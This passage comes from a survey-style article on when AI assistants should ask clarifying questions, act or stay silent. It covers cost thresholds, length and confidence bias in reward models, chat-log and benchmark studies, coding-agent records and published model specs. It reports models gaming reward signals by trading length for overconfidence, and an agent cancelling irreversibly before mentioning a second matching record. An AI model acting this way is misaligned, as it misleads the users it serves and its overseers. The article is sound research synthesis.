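Guessing now beats asking, which still yields 0.9. A correction takes more effort than answering a question, but only half of users have to make one, while everyone has to answer the question. If a correction costs $k$, asking is better only when

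$$(1-p) \, k > c$$

With these costs, the assistant should ask only if its guess has more than a two-thirds chance of being wrong.

The advantage of guessing is small, though, and depends on users noticing a wrong guess and saying what they wanted instead. If they write only "not that one," the assistant may have to try PDF and then website, and guessing yields 0.895, slightly less than asking. Asking is also better if more than about 6 percent of wrong guesses go unnoticed and are worth nothing.

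Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested whether assistants adjust to the possibility of correction. Their system, REVOIR, simulates the answer to a question and the correction of a guess before choosing whether to ask or guess. In a test with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and simulated users, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct it, and the total number of questions and corrections fell. With every other method, both numbers rose. REVOIR looks only one step ahead, and the researchers have not tried it with real users.

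In *Analysing Mixed Initiatives and Search Strategies during Conversational Search*, Aliannejadi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) modeled search systems that ask for feedback either before or after showing results. Clarifying questions worked better before the results, and suggestions for a new search worked better after them. The best strategy depended on how much effort feedback took compared with typing another query, and on how good the original query's results were.

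An action that can't be undone changes the calculation much more. Suppose the user writes "Delete the page" to an agent that can edit all three files, and permanently deleting the wrong page does harm worth 5. Guessing now yields 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2, while asking still yields 0.9. The agent should ask unless it is more than 98 percent sure. An assistant may therefore need to ask before it acts, even when it is sure enough to guess if it were only giving instructions.

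Even a reversible action is safe only if the user learns that it may need reversing. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports that agents acted more readily when an action could be undone, but often didn't tell the user what they had found. In one test with an irreversible cancellation, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned a second matching record in 63 percent of the runs where it acted, but only after the cancellation had gone through.

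### When to speak at all

In a group chat, or when an assistant watches someone work, nobody may have asked it for anything. Let $p$ be the probability that a remark would be useful, $B$ the benefit if it is, and $C$ the cost if it is unwanted. Silence is worth 0, so speaking is better when

$$pB - (1-p)C > 0$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Suppose some friends are planning a trip, and the assistant could add a fact about the town. If a welcome fact is worth +1 and an unwanted one −3, the assistant should speak only if the chance that the fact is welcome exceeds 3/4. Now suppose it suspects that the friends are about to book a train for the wrong day. If a useful warning is worth +9 and a needless one −1, the threshold falls to 1/10, so the assistant should speak even if it is probably wrong. A rule such as "speak only when confident" would keep it silent here. In training,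 developers can penalize missed chances and unwanted remarks in the same ratio.

Doctors have long used the same formula. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's model for deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes the threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which equals $C/(B+C)$. A treatment that helps greatly and harms little is therefore worth giving even on fairly weak evidence that the patient has the disease.

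The user may need help and still not want the assistant's offer. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, therefore estimate the two probabilities separately. Their system speaks when the probability that the user will accept is at least

$$\frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + p_{\text{need}} \, C_{\text{missed help}}}$$

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 when the user certainly needs help and 0.8 when the chance that they need it is 0.25.

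These thresholds apply to a choice between speaking now and never speaking, but Tang and colleagues point out that an assistant that stays silent can usually speak later. Suppose someone in a group chat asks when a museum closes, and there is a 60 percent chance that nobody else will answer. With $B$ and $C$ both 1, replying at once yields 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the threshold rule favors replying. But if the assistant waits a minute, it can see whether anyone has replied and answer only if nobody has. If the delay reduces the benefit of its answer to 0.8, waiting yields 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Waiting is better here because the assistant learns whether its answer is needed without asking anyone.

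### Where the numbers come from

Nobody knows the costs precisely, and small differences in them can change the best move. In the example with corrections, a question costs 0.1, but asking would be better than guessing if it cost less than 0.075. The cost may be lower for someone at a keyboard than for someone typing on a phone in the street. Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2022) say in *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search* that researchers still need to measure such costs before their model can make predictions for a particular setting. A developer can give a model a stated cost per question, but whoever picks the number still has to estimate it.

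People in the same conversation can also disagree about when an AI should speak. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) asked participants in group chats when it should have spoken, and treats their lasting disagreements as real differences in preference, not errors. No single threshold can suit a group whose members mind interruptions to different degrees. The harm from speaking or staying silent also changes over time. Fu and colleagues note that missing a chance to help matters more near a deadline, and that an interruption bothers people less when they are visibly stuck.

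The probabilities must also be calibrated, so that events given an 80 percent probability happen about 80 percent of the time. Fu and colleagues tested three thresholds on a model that they had not trained to estimate these probabilities. A fixed threshold of 0.5 caught 92 percent of the moments when help was welcome, and 28 percent of its interventions were unwanted. A threshold based on the costs caught only 39 percent of those moments, and 40 percent of its interventions were unwanted. A third threshold, which included the estimated need for help, did better than the cost-based one but worse than the fixed one. A more cautious rule should make a larger share of interventions welcome, so the model's probabilities were probably a poor guide to when people wanted help.

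Dong and colleagues' method had a similar problem when the penalty for asking was high. It matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, but with a penalty of 0.2 per question it scored −0.96 in a guessing game where never asking scored 0. An agent that correctly judged which questions were worth the penalty could not, on average, do worse than one that never asked, so the method must have overestimated the value of the answers.

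Finally, a question changes what the user does next. The worked example assumes everyone answers, but some people will give up or go elsewhere. If more than one user in five leaves instead of answering, and leaving is worth nothing, giving all three sets of instructions is better than asking. Other users may change their minds. Someone asked why they want to delete the page may realize they only want to hide it, which was not one of the three readings the assistant considered.

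Tang and colleagues observe that a system's records show when users reject its bad suggestions, but not whether users needed help when it stayed silent. The records therefore give developers much better evidence about the harm done by speaking than about the harm done by staying silent.

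## What preference data rewards

Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that raters who see only the next message undervalue questions. Some preference datasets are public, so researchers can check which replies raters picked and what reward models learned from those picks. Most of this research is about length, which matters for restraint because a clarifying question is usually much shorter than an answer. A rater or reward model that favors long replies will therefore tend to score questions lower. A few studies look at questions directly.

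### From choices to scores

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two public preference datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of replies, and four raters judge each pair as a tie or mark one reply as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters score each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Developers typically combine the raters' labels by majority vote before training a reward model.

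Raters may also work from written guidelines. Under those for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), length should usually have no direct effect on the ranking, though it may break a tie. Short answers that leave out important information lose points for completeness. A strict rater could mark down a clarifying question for the same reason, since it provides nothing the user asked for.

A mild preference among raters can have a large effect once training starts to maximize the reward model's scores. Suppose raters choose an answer over a question in 60 percent of pairs. Under the formula given earlier, the answer should then score $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, higher. The model that best satisfies the RLHF objective is

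$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so the odds of answering instead of asking go up by a factor of $e^{0.41/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, that factor is about 58, and a model that used to ask half the time would ask less than 2 percent of the time. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but it pushes in the same direction.

### How much of the reward came from length

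In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B models on three preference datasets using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard RLHF algorithm at the time. Replies got longer on all three. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they sorted replies into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin, since any gain there came from something other than length.

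| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | People comparing answers to questions | Upvotes on a technical Q&A site | A model prompted to write better and worse replies |
| Pairs in which the longer reply won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after standard PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
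| Win rate when length was the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a score that depended only on how close a reply came to a target length. The resulting models beat the original fine-tuned model about as often as models trained with standard PPO did. The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may also favor long replies. Length alone doesn't explain the wins. When the researchers sampled eight replies from the fine-tuned WebGPT model and kept the longest, the replies averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 percent of comparisons. The model trained on length won 56 percent with replies averaging 118 tokens. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to be more descriptive to write longer replies.

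The WebGPT raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward model's scores for replies to the same prompt correlated with length at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length.

Balancing the data so that long and short replies won equally often had mixed results. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation with length, but the reward model then predicted raters' choices only 52.6 percent of the time, barely better than chance. On Stack, the model trained on balanced data wrote replies averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before PPO, and beat the standard PPO model in 57 percent of comparisons. A reward model can evidently learn without relying on length if the data contain other features that predict raters' choices.

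### Whether longer answers are simply better

Raters might have good reason to choose longer answers, which can include more facts, steps and examples. Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length may be legitimate. To test this, researchers have to separate length from the extra content that usually comes with it.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects statistically for the effect of reply length on a benchmark's results. In the benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. One GPT-4 model won 22.9 percent of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3 percent when told to give as much detail as possible. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. When they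 set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rates, the range narrowed to between 41.9 and 51.6 percent.

The corrected ranking also came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between replies from two anonymous models, with the correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. If human voters valued length as much as the AI judge did, removing its effect should have made the match worse. The improvement is only suggestive, since it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Length control also helps clarifying questions only to a limited extent, because a judge who marks a question down for containing no answer would do so even if it were as long as the answer.

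In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each reply to exaggerate one feature, such as length, list formatting or vagueness. The model then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so both versions were its rewrites and differed mainly in the one feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three AI judges.

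Across five features, reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases. Disagreement was among the highest on vagueness, at more than half of pairs, with the models often scoring a string of broad claims above a few specific ones. The models also differed clearly from people on length. They disagreed with people on structure only about 15 percent of the time, because people also liked lists. Raters had favored lists in the training data too, choosing the reply with list formatting 65.5 percent of the time when only one of the two used it.

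The researchers then added training pairs in which the reply with an exaggerated feature was the rejected one. Disagreement over vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points and disagreement over length by only 3.4, while disagreement over structure rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent.

These results fit together if length is a fair but imperfect sign of quality. The rewriter added words without adding much information, whereas in ordinary pairs the longer reply often contains more information. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) also analyzed MultiPref and found that experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all favored the wordier reply, though experts did so least. So among finished answers, longer ones are probably often better, although reward models rely on length more than people do. That doesn't settle whether the assistant should have asked a question first, because thorough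 instructions for Word can be better than brief ones and still be useless to someone with a PDF.

### Length bias in newer reward models

Developers have worked on this problem since 2023, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a wordy version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. An unbiased reward model should score both correct versions above the wrong answer equally often. A model from 2023 did better with the wordy version. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, more often scored the wrong answer above the correct one when the correct one was wordy.

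Curation can also target other surface cues. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), whose model family includes three of the five models, reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences taught early versions to rely on cues such as text format. Other corrections leave the training data unchanged. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a correction for length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text that is applied at scoring time. Fein and colleagues compare the reward model's internal activity on wordy and concise answers, and remove the component that distinguishes them. In the older model, this cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy on a general benchmark fell slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

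A shorter reply isn't necessarily a more restrained one, though. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for every token. Its replies became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. The model had apparently replaced length with other features that raise the score. The researchers also reviewed 30 published corrections for such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution.

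Reward models that favor confident answers may also discourage questions, because an assistant that asks one admits that it is missing something. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6 percent. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it wasn't hedged. A developer could therefore remove length bias and still have a reward model that discourages admitting uncertainty.

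### The Grounding Gaps study

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, studied grounding directly. They counted three grounding acts:

- A clarification checks what the other person meant. When a student says she is the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor," the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?"
- A follow-up asks for more about something already understood, such as "Are you happy about the new position?"
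- An acknowledgment shows understanding, as "I see" does. It counted only if the message did nothing else, so "I understand" followed by advice did not qualify.

The researchers took 100 written conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they had a model write a replacement based on the real conversation up to that point. GPT-4 labeled the acts in both the original messages and the replacements. Its labels matched those of two researchers well on a test sample, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.89.

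Two measures were used to compare models with people. The first was the rate, the share of messages that contained an act. The second was Cohen's kappa, which measures whether the model and the person used an act at the same points. Kappa is 0 when they agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. An assistant that asked a question every time would have a high rate but a kappa of 0.

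On average, the models' messages were 77.5 percent less likely than people's to contain a grounding act, though the gap varied by setting. In English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-ups about as often as the teachers did (11.6 percent of messages versus 12.0 percent), but it asked for clarification in 0.6 percent of messages, compared with 3.8 percent for the teachers. It never asked for clarification in the support or persuasion conversations. Its average kappa was 0.11 for follow-ups and acknowledgments and close to 0 for clarifications.

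People don't fully agree about when to ask, either. The researchers had pairs of therapists and counselors independently continue 50 of the support conversations. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.36 for follow-ups, 0.29 for acknowledgments and 0.48 for clarifications, though there were only four clarification cases. The models fell well short of even this modest level of agreement.

Prompting GPT-3.5 to clarify, follow up and acknowledge when necessary, without overdoing it, raised its follow-up rate in the support conversations from 10.8 to 42.3 percent, compared with a human rate of 27.9 percent. Kappa for follow-ups improved from 0.12 to 0.26, but clarifications still came at the wrong moments, with a kappa just below 0.

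#### What preference optimization changed

To find out which training step was responsible, Shaikh and colleagues first fine-tuned the open model Mistral 7B and tested it at ten points during training. Its agreement with people showed no trend. They then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset, and agreement fell for all three acts as training continued.

They also tested Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human preference data. After PPO, the rate of grounding acts was 7.0 percent lower than after fine-tuning alone, and kappa was 39.0 percent lower. With DPO, the drops were 12.1 and 42.5 percent. These are relative changes averaged over the three acts. The figures for each act under PPO, all from the support conversations, differ quite a bit from these averages.

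| Act | Rate among people | Rate before PPO | Rate after PPO | Kappa before PPO | Kappa after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 27.9% | 15.2% | 12.1% | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Acknowledgment | 12.9% | 16.7% | 14.1% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Clarification | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Clarifications became slightly more common after PPO, but the rise amounts to about four of roughly 1,100 labeled messages and could easily be chance. The Mistral model's rates were also mixed after DPO, with fewer follow-ups but more clarifications and acknowledgments. Agreement fell for every act in both models. The study is therefore good evidence that preference training moved grounding acts away from the moments where people use them, but weak evidence that it made clarifying questions rarer.

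People's behavior is also an imperfect target. Most of these conversations were between paid online workers, and a supporter who asked a question at a given point was not necessarily right to do so.

### Do raters prefer answers to questions?

Shaikh and colleagues looked for a cause in the preference data by counting assistant replies that contained questions. In UltraFeedback, 13.8 percent of preferred replies contained one, compared with 18.4 percent of rejected replies. They conclude that the dataset signals that questions are unwelcome. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the count included every kind of question, even an offer of more help after a full answer. Replies with questions may also have come more often from weaker models and been rejected for other reasons. UltraFeedback is also synthetic, so its ratings come from an AI rather than from people.

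Zhang and colleagues also used an AI judge, in a closer comparison of replies to prompts that leave out necessary information. They used GPT-4o to separate replies that asked for clarification from replies that covered several possible meanings. The judge gave the clarifying replies an average of 6.94 out of 10 and the others 8.48. In another benchmark, they found six incomplete requests where one model asked a question instead of answering, and the model that asked lost in five. Both results fit the single-message scores in the worked example about deleting a page. But the researchers didn't match the replies for quality, so some of the questions may have been poor.

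The effect is smaller in human votes. Findeis and colleagues had a language model mark which of two Chatbot Arena replies showed a given trait more, then checked whether voters had picked that reply. Their strength measure multiplies kappa by the share of pairs in which one reply shows the trait more than the other.

| Trait of the reply | Strength in Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | +0.17 |
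| More verbose | +0.16 |
| More factually correct | +0.11 |
| More openly uncertain or limited | −0.05 |
| Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

The figure for follow-up questions, −0.03, is close to zero, but its meaning depends on how often the two replies in a pair differed in this trait. If they differed in every pair, voters chose the reply ending in a question 48.5 percent of the time. If they differed in only a fifth of pairs, voters chose it in 42.5 percent of those pairs. Either result is a mild dislike, though training can magnify it. A reply that ends with a question may also have answered the request first, and many users find a routine "Would you like to know more?" tiresome for reasons that don't apply to a necessary question.

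The claim that raters prefer answers over questions has been only partly measured. AI judges score clarifying replies lower, and human voters slightly disfavor a closing question. It is still an inference that people reject useful clarifying questions because they can't see the next turn. None of these studies had people choose between a good question and a good answer to the same incomplete request. Nor did any compare that choice with one made after seeing where the question led, as some later training methods do.

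### Problems with the judgments themselves

Raters often disagree. Zhang and colleagues found conflicting preferences on 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding slight differences. In a sample of disagreements they read by hand, wordiness played a part in 38 percent of those from MultiPref and 44 percent of those from HelpSteer2, and an incomplete request played a part in about a fifth. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person.

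This disagreement is lost in a majority vote. If 60 percent of raters want the long reply about necklaces, the training label records only that the long reply won. Standard reward models scored one reply clearly higher on divisive pairs, much as they did when raters agreed, and the size of the gap didn't help distinguish the two cases. Models that predict the spread of ratings as well as the average identified divisive pairs better, which would let developers treat those pairs differently.

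Raters also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same reply in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. If each rater has a usual choice and makes it with the same probability every time, that probability is about 80 percent, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The sample is small, and the task was unusual because it concerned how assistants use their memory of a user. Random errors of this kind make weak preferences harder to learn, so easy cues such as length can have more influence. They are not a bias against questions, because they mostly cancel out in a large dataset.

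Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some ratings don't express a preference. They cite decades of survey research showing that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. In one dataset of harm ratings, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Those ratings were value judgments, and people probably have less settled opinions about values than about which of two recipes is clearer. Judging whether a question was worth asking may be closer to rating harm, since the rater has to imagine being a user with a particular need. Raters can also interpret "helpful" differently, and one who takes it to mean informative will mark a clarifying question lower than one who takes it to mean responsive to the person.

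### Open datasets and commercial assistants

Nearly all of this evidence comes from public datasets and small open models, several from 2023 or earlier. Leading developers collect their own preference data and could tell raters to reward a well-chosen question, or add pairs in which the question is the preferred response. Zhang and colleagues note that the makers of systems such as Claude and GPT already instruct them not to settle on a single reading of an ambiguous request. Later training steps, such as training on checkable answers, can change this behavior again.

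Public preference data is even less informative about silence. Both candidates are always written replies, so a rater who thinks the assistant should have said nothing cannot record that.

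## How deployed assistants behave, from chat logs, products and published rules

Chat logs record how an assistant behaved after all of its training, including the stages that companies keep private. They also contain the user's next message, which the raters who produce preference data usually don't see. But they don't record what the user wanted, so researchers have to infer it from signs such as a correction or a repeated request.

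### Who asks in chat logs

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, looked for such signs in three English-language collections. WildChat contains conversations between several OpenAI models and people who shared their data in exchange for free access. The second collection comes from Bing Chat, a Microsoft service that ran on OpenAI's models. In MultiWOZ, both sides are people, and one plays the assistant.

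GPT-4o-mini labeled each message by what it did, and its labels matched those of three researchers fairly well (average F1 score of 0.75). The labels "clarification" and "follow-up" had roughly the same meanings as in the Grounding Gaps study, and at first the researchers often disagreed about which was which. Other labels included repairs ("I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python"), reformulations, where the user rewords the same request, and overresponses, which give more than the user reasonably asked for.

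| | AI assistant (WildChat and Bing Chat) | Person playing the assistant (MultiWOZ) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant messages that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| User messages that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| User messages that repair | 18% | 3% |
| User messages that reformulate | 5% | 4% |
| Assistant messages that overrespond | 45% | 5% |
| User follow-ups for each assistant follow-up | 15.6 | 1.7 |

Shaikh and colleagues report that AI assistants were three times less likely to clarify than their own users were. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ clarified as rarely as the AI did, so these figures don't show that a human assistant would have asked more clarifying questions.

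The clearer difference is that users corrected the AI six times as often as they corrected a person. The human assistants seldom said more than necessary and asked more follow-up questions relative to their users, which may have prevented misunderstandings. The requests they received may also have been easier to understand. The researchers warn that differences between the tasks make direct comparison difficult.

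Some users started a new session instead of correcting the assistant. Among WildChat users with several conversations, 10.7 percent of sessions began by fixing or rephrasing a request from the previous 30 minutes.

Trouble also tended to continue from one turn to the next. In WildChat, 12 percent of first turns contained a repair, reformulation or restart, but the probability rose to 30 percent when the previous turn had contained one. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8 and 32 percent. Part of this increase may occur because a user can hardly correct a reply before receiving one. Repairs and reformulations made up about 23 percent of all user messages to the AI assistants, which is much closer to 30 percent than the first-turn figures are. Early trouble predicts later trouble in these logs, but some requests are difficult from start to finish, so this doesn't establish that an early clarifying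 question would have prevented the later trouble.

### Testing models on requests from the logs

Shaikh and colleagues then used WildChat to build a benchmark called Rifts. They trained a small model, the forecaster, to predict from a user's message what kind of message the user would send after the assistant's reply. This is hard because the forecaster doesn't see the reply. It scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while GPT-4o-mini, prompted with a few examples, scored 0.51.

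The benchmark consists of 1,740 opening messages, chosen mainly from those where the forecaster was both correct and most confident. The right move depends on what it predicted:

- If the user would probably correct the assistant or try to clear something up, the assistant should ask a clarifying question. One such message is just "I need to remove a heart."
- If the user would probably build on the reply, the assistant should ask a follow-up question. An example is a request for a heading for a digital marketing agency.
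- If the user would probably do neither, the assistant should simply answer, as when someone asks which of two slogans is better.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1, chose the right move 23 percent of the time on average, below the 33 percent expected from choosing among the three moves at random. They correctly handled 96 percent of the messages that needed only an answer, but made the right move on only 2 percent of the others. o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did no better than GPT-4o.

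The low scores show that these models almost always answered at once, but doing so may sometimes have been reasonable. The benchmark's correct response to "What causes tailbone pain?" is a clarifying question, although a short list of common causes could be a good start. The correct response to a request to predict a soccer match is also a question, partly because the models behind WildChat couldn't look up current information. An assistant with web search might not need to ask. The answer key is based on how users responded to older OpenAI models, and nobody continued the test conversations to see whether a question led to better help.

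Adding an instruction to ask whenever a forecaster predicted trouble raised Llama 3.1 8B to 54 percent. That forecaster and the one used to choose the test messages were trained by the same method, though on different parts of WildChat. Much of the gain may therefore come from the similarity between the two forecasters' predictions. The result shows that a small model can ask when told to, which is easier than recognizing when to ask.

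### When a coding agent stops to ask

Coding agents work for longer between messages, so a wrong guess can waste more time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Half of its turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous fall. During a turn, Claude can stop to ask a question, or the user can interrupt it.

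In a sample of 500,000 sessions, people interrupted Claude more often as tasks got more complex, and Claude's requests for clarification increased even faster. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Under the theory, Claude should ask more on harder tasks if they leave it less sure what the user wants.

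Claude also classified the reasons for stopping, using separate samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
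| Because the request was vague or incomplete | 13% | They could carry on without more help | 7% |
| To ask for login details or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To have the user approve an action first | 11% | The requirements changed partway through | 5% |

Only 13 percent of Claude's stops were mainly to clarify a vague or incomplete request. In a larger share, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, which gives the user more say even if the request was clear. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures.

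Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9 percent of turns. If a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections for this group too, these users gave such help in roughly 3 percent of turns. Claude might have prevented some of these interruptions by asking a question. In other cases, Claude may have made a mistake, or the user may have noticed the problem only after seeing the work.

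Interruptions are also a poor measure of dissatisfaction. New users interrupted Claude in about 5 percent of turns, less often than experienced users, but they approved more actions one by one and so had less need to interrupt. New users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people who had used it 750 times. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching Claude work and interrupting when needed.

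That approach works best when users can undo mistakes. In a separate sample of about a million actions from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build on Claude, Claude judged only 0.8 percent to be irreversible. If that estimate is right, the stronger case for asking first applies to a small fraction of agents' actions, though these include sending emails to customers.

### Voice agents that answer any speech

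Voice agents have no send button, so many of them infer the end of a turn from silence. Software detects when someone starts and stops speaking, and the agent replies once the silence has lasted long enough. These agents therefore reply after every stretch of speech they hear, just as an ordinary chatbot replies after every message.

*Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) examines video from 2022 of museum visitors talking to Pepper, a humanoid robot, and video from 2025 of people at home using ChatGPT's advanced voice mode while they played cards or read the newspaper. Pepper followed scripted rules, whereas ChatGPT could respond to almost anything, but in both settings people had to manage the risk that whatever they said, even to someone else, would set off an unwanted reply.

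Such an agent treats every long enough silence as its chance to speak. If Ana asks Ben a question at the card table, only Ben should answer, but the agent may reply once she stops talking. It also can't tell a backchannel from an attempt to take a turn, so if someone says "uh huh" to encourage it to continue, it may stop and respond. Rudaz and colleagues cite earlier research that found voice assistants also interrupted people with dementia when they paused mid-sentence.

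OpenAI had not published how advanced voice mode decided when to speak. Rudaz and colleagues inferred the silence rule from documentation for the service behind the voice mode and from users' complaints about interruptions. At the time, almost no commercial products used systems that continuously predict the end of a turn or listen while speaking.

The study's detailed analysis of recorded scenes can show how people adjust to an agent, but not how often unwanted replies occur. It also suggests that text logs can miss an agent's lack of restraint, because a person who stays quiet to avoid triggering the agent leaves no message.

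### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Some of its rules are firm, and others are defaults that developers or users can change. The weakest are guidelines, which context can override without anyone saying so.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate." The October version (OpenAI, 2025) still includes this advice. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February version, also lists a general rule to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, but only as a guideline.

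OpenAI noted when announcing the February version that it also covered programmatic use, in which software rather than a person may receive the model's output. A clarifying question is much less useful there, because the software may be unable to answer it and may fail if it receives a question instead of, say, a date.

OpenAI revised the document several times in 2026. The August update removed guidance that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe as outdated advice for models that didn't yet reason before answering. The current version, from October 29, 2026, is organized around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

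OpenAI's current Model Spec still calls for clarification as needed, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings where it can. It should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. For example, it can point out that someone might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants."

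Covering several meanings of a request can conflict with asking which one applies. The better choice depends on the consequences of each, as the example about deleting a page showed. A rule to clarify "as needed" leaves that judgment to the model, so its training still determines how often it asks.

OpenAI now gives less direction on length and style, having dropped most of its detailed style rules in October. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should depend more on each user's preferences, which the model can learn from earlier conversations if it has access to them. The model could then ask fewer questions, but a user who liked long answers about history may want a short one about a train.

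Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution that it uses to train Claude. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic says the document describes its vision for Claude's values and behavior and the reasons behind them. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on principles and rules of action. In its study of coding agents, Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same.

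OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude and the constitution. The Rifts results came out a month after the February 2025 Model Spec, and the OpenAI models in that test almost never asked clarifying questions. OpenAI had built those models before it published that version, so the results aren't evidence that the guideline failed. They still show why anyone who wants to know how often a model asks such questions has to test it.

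### ChatGPT in group chats

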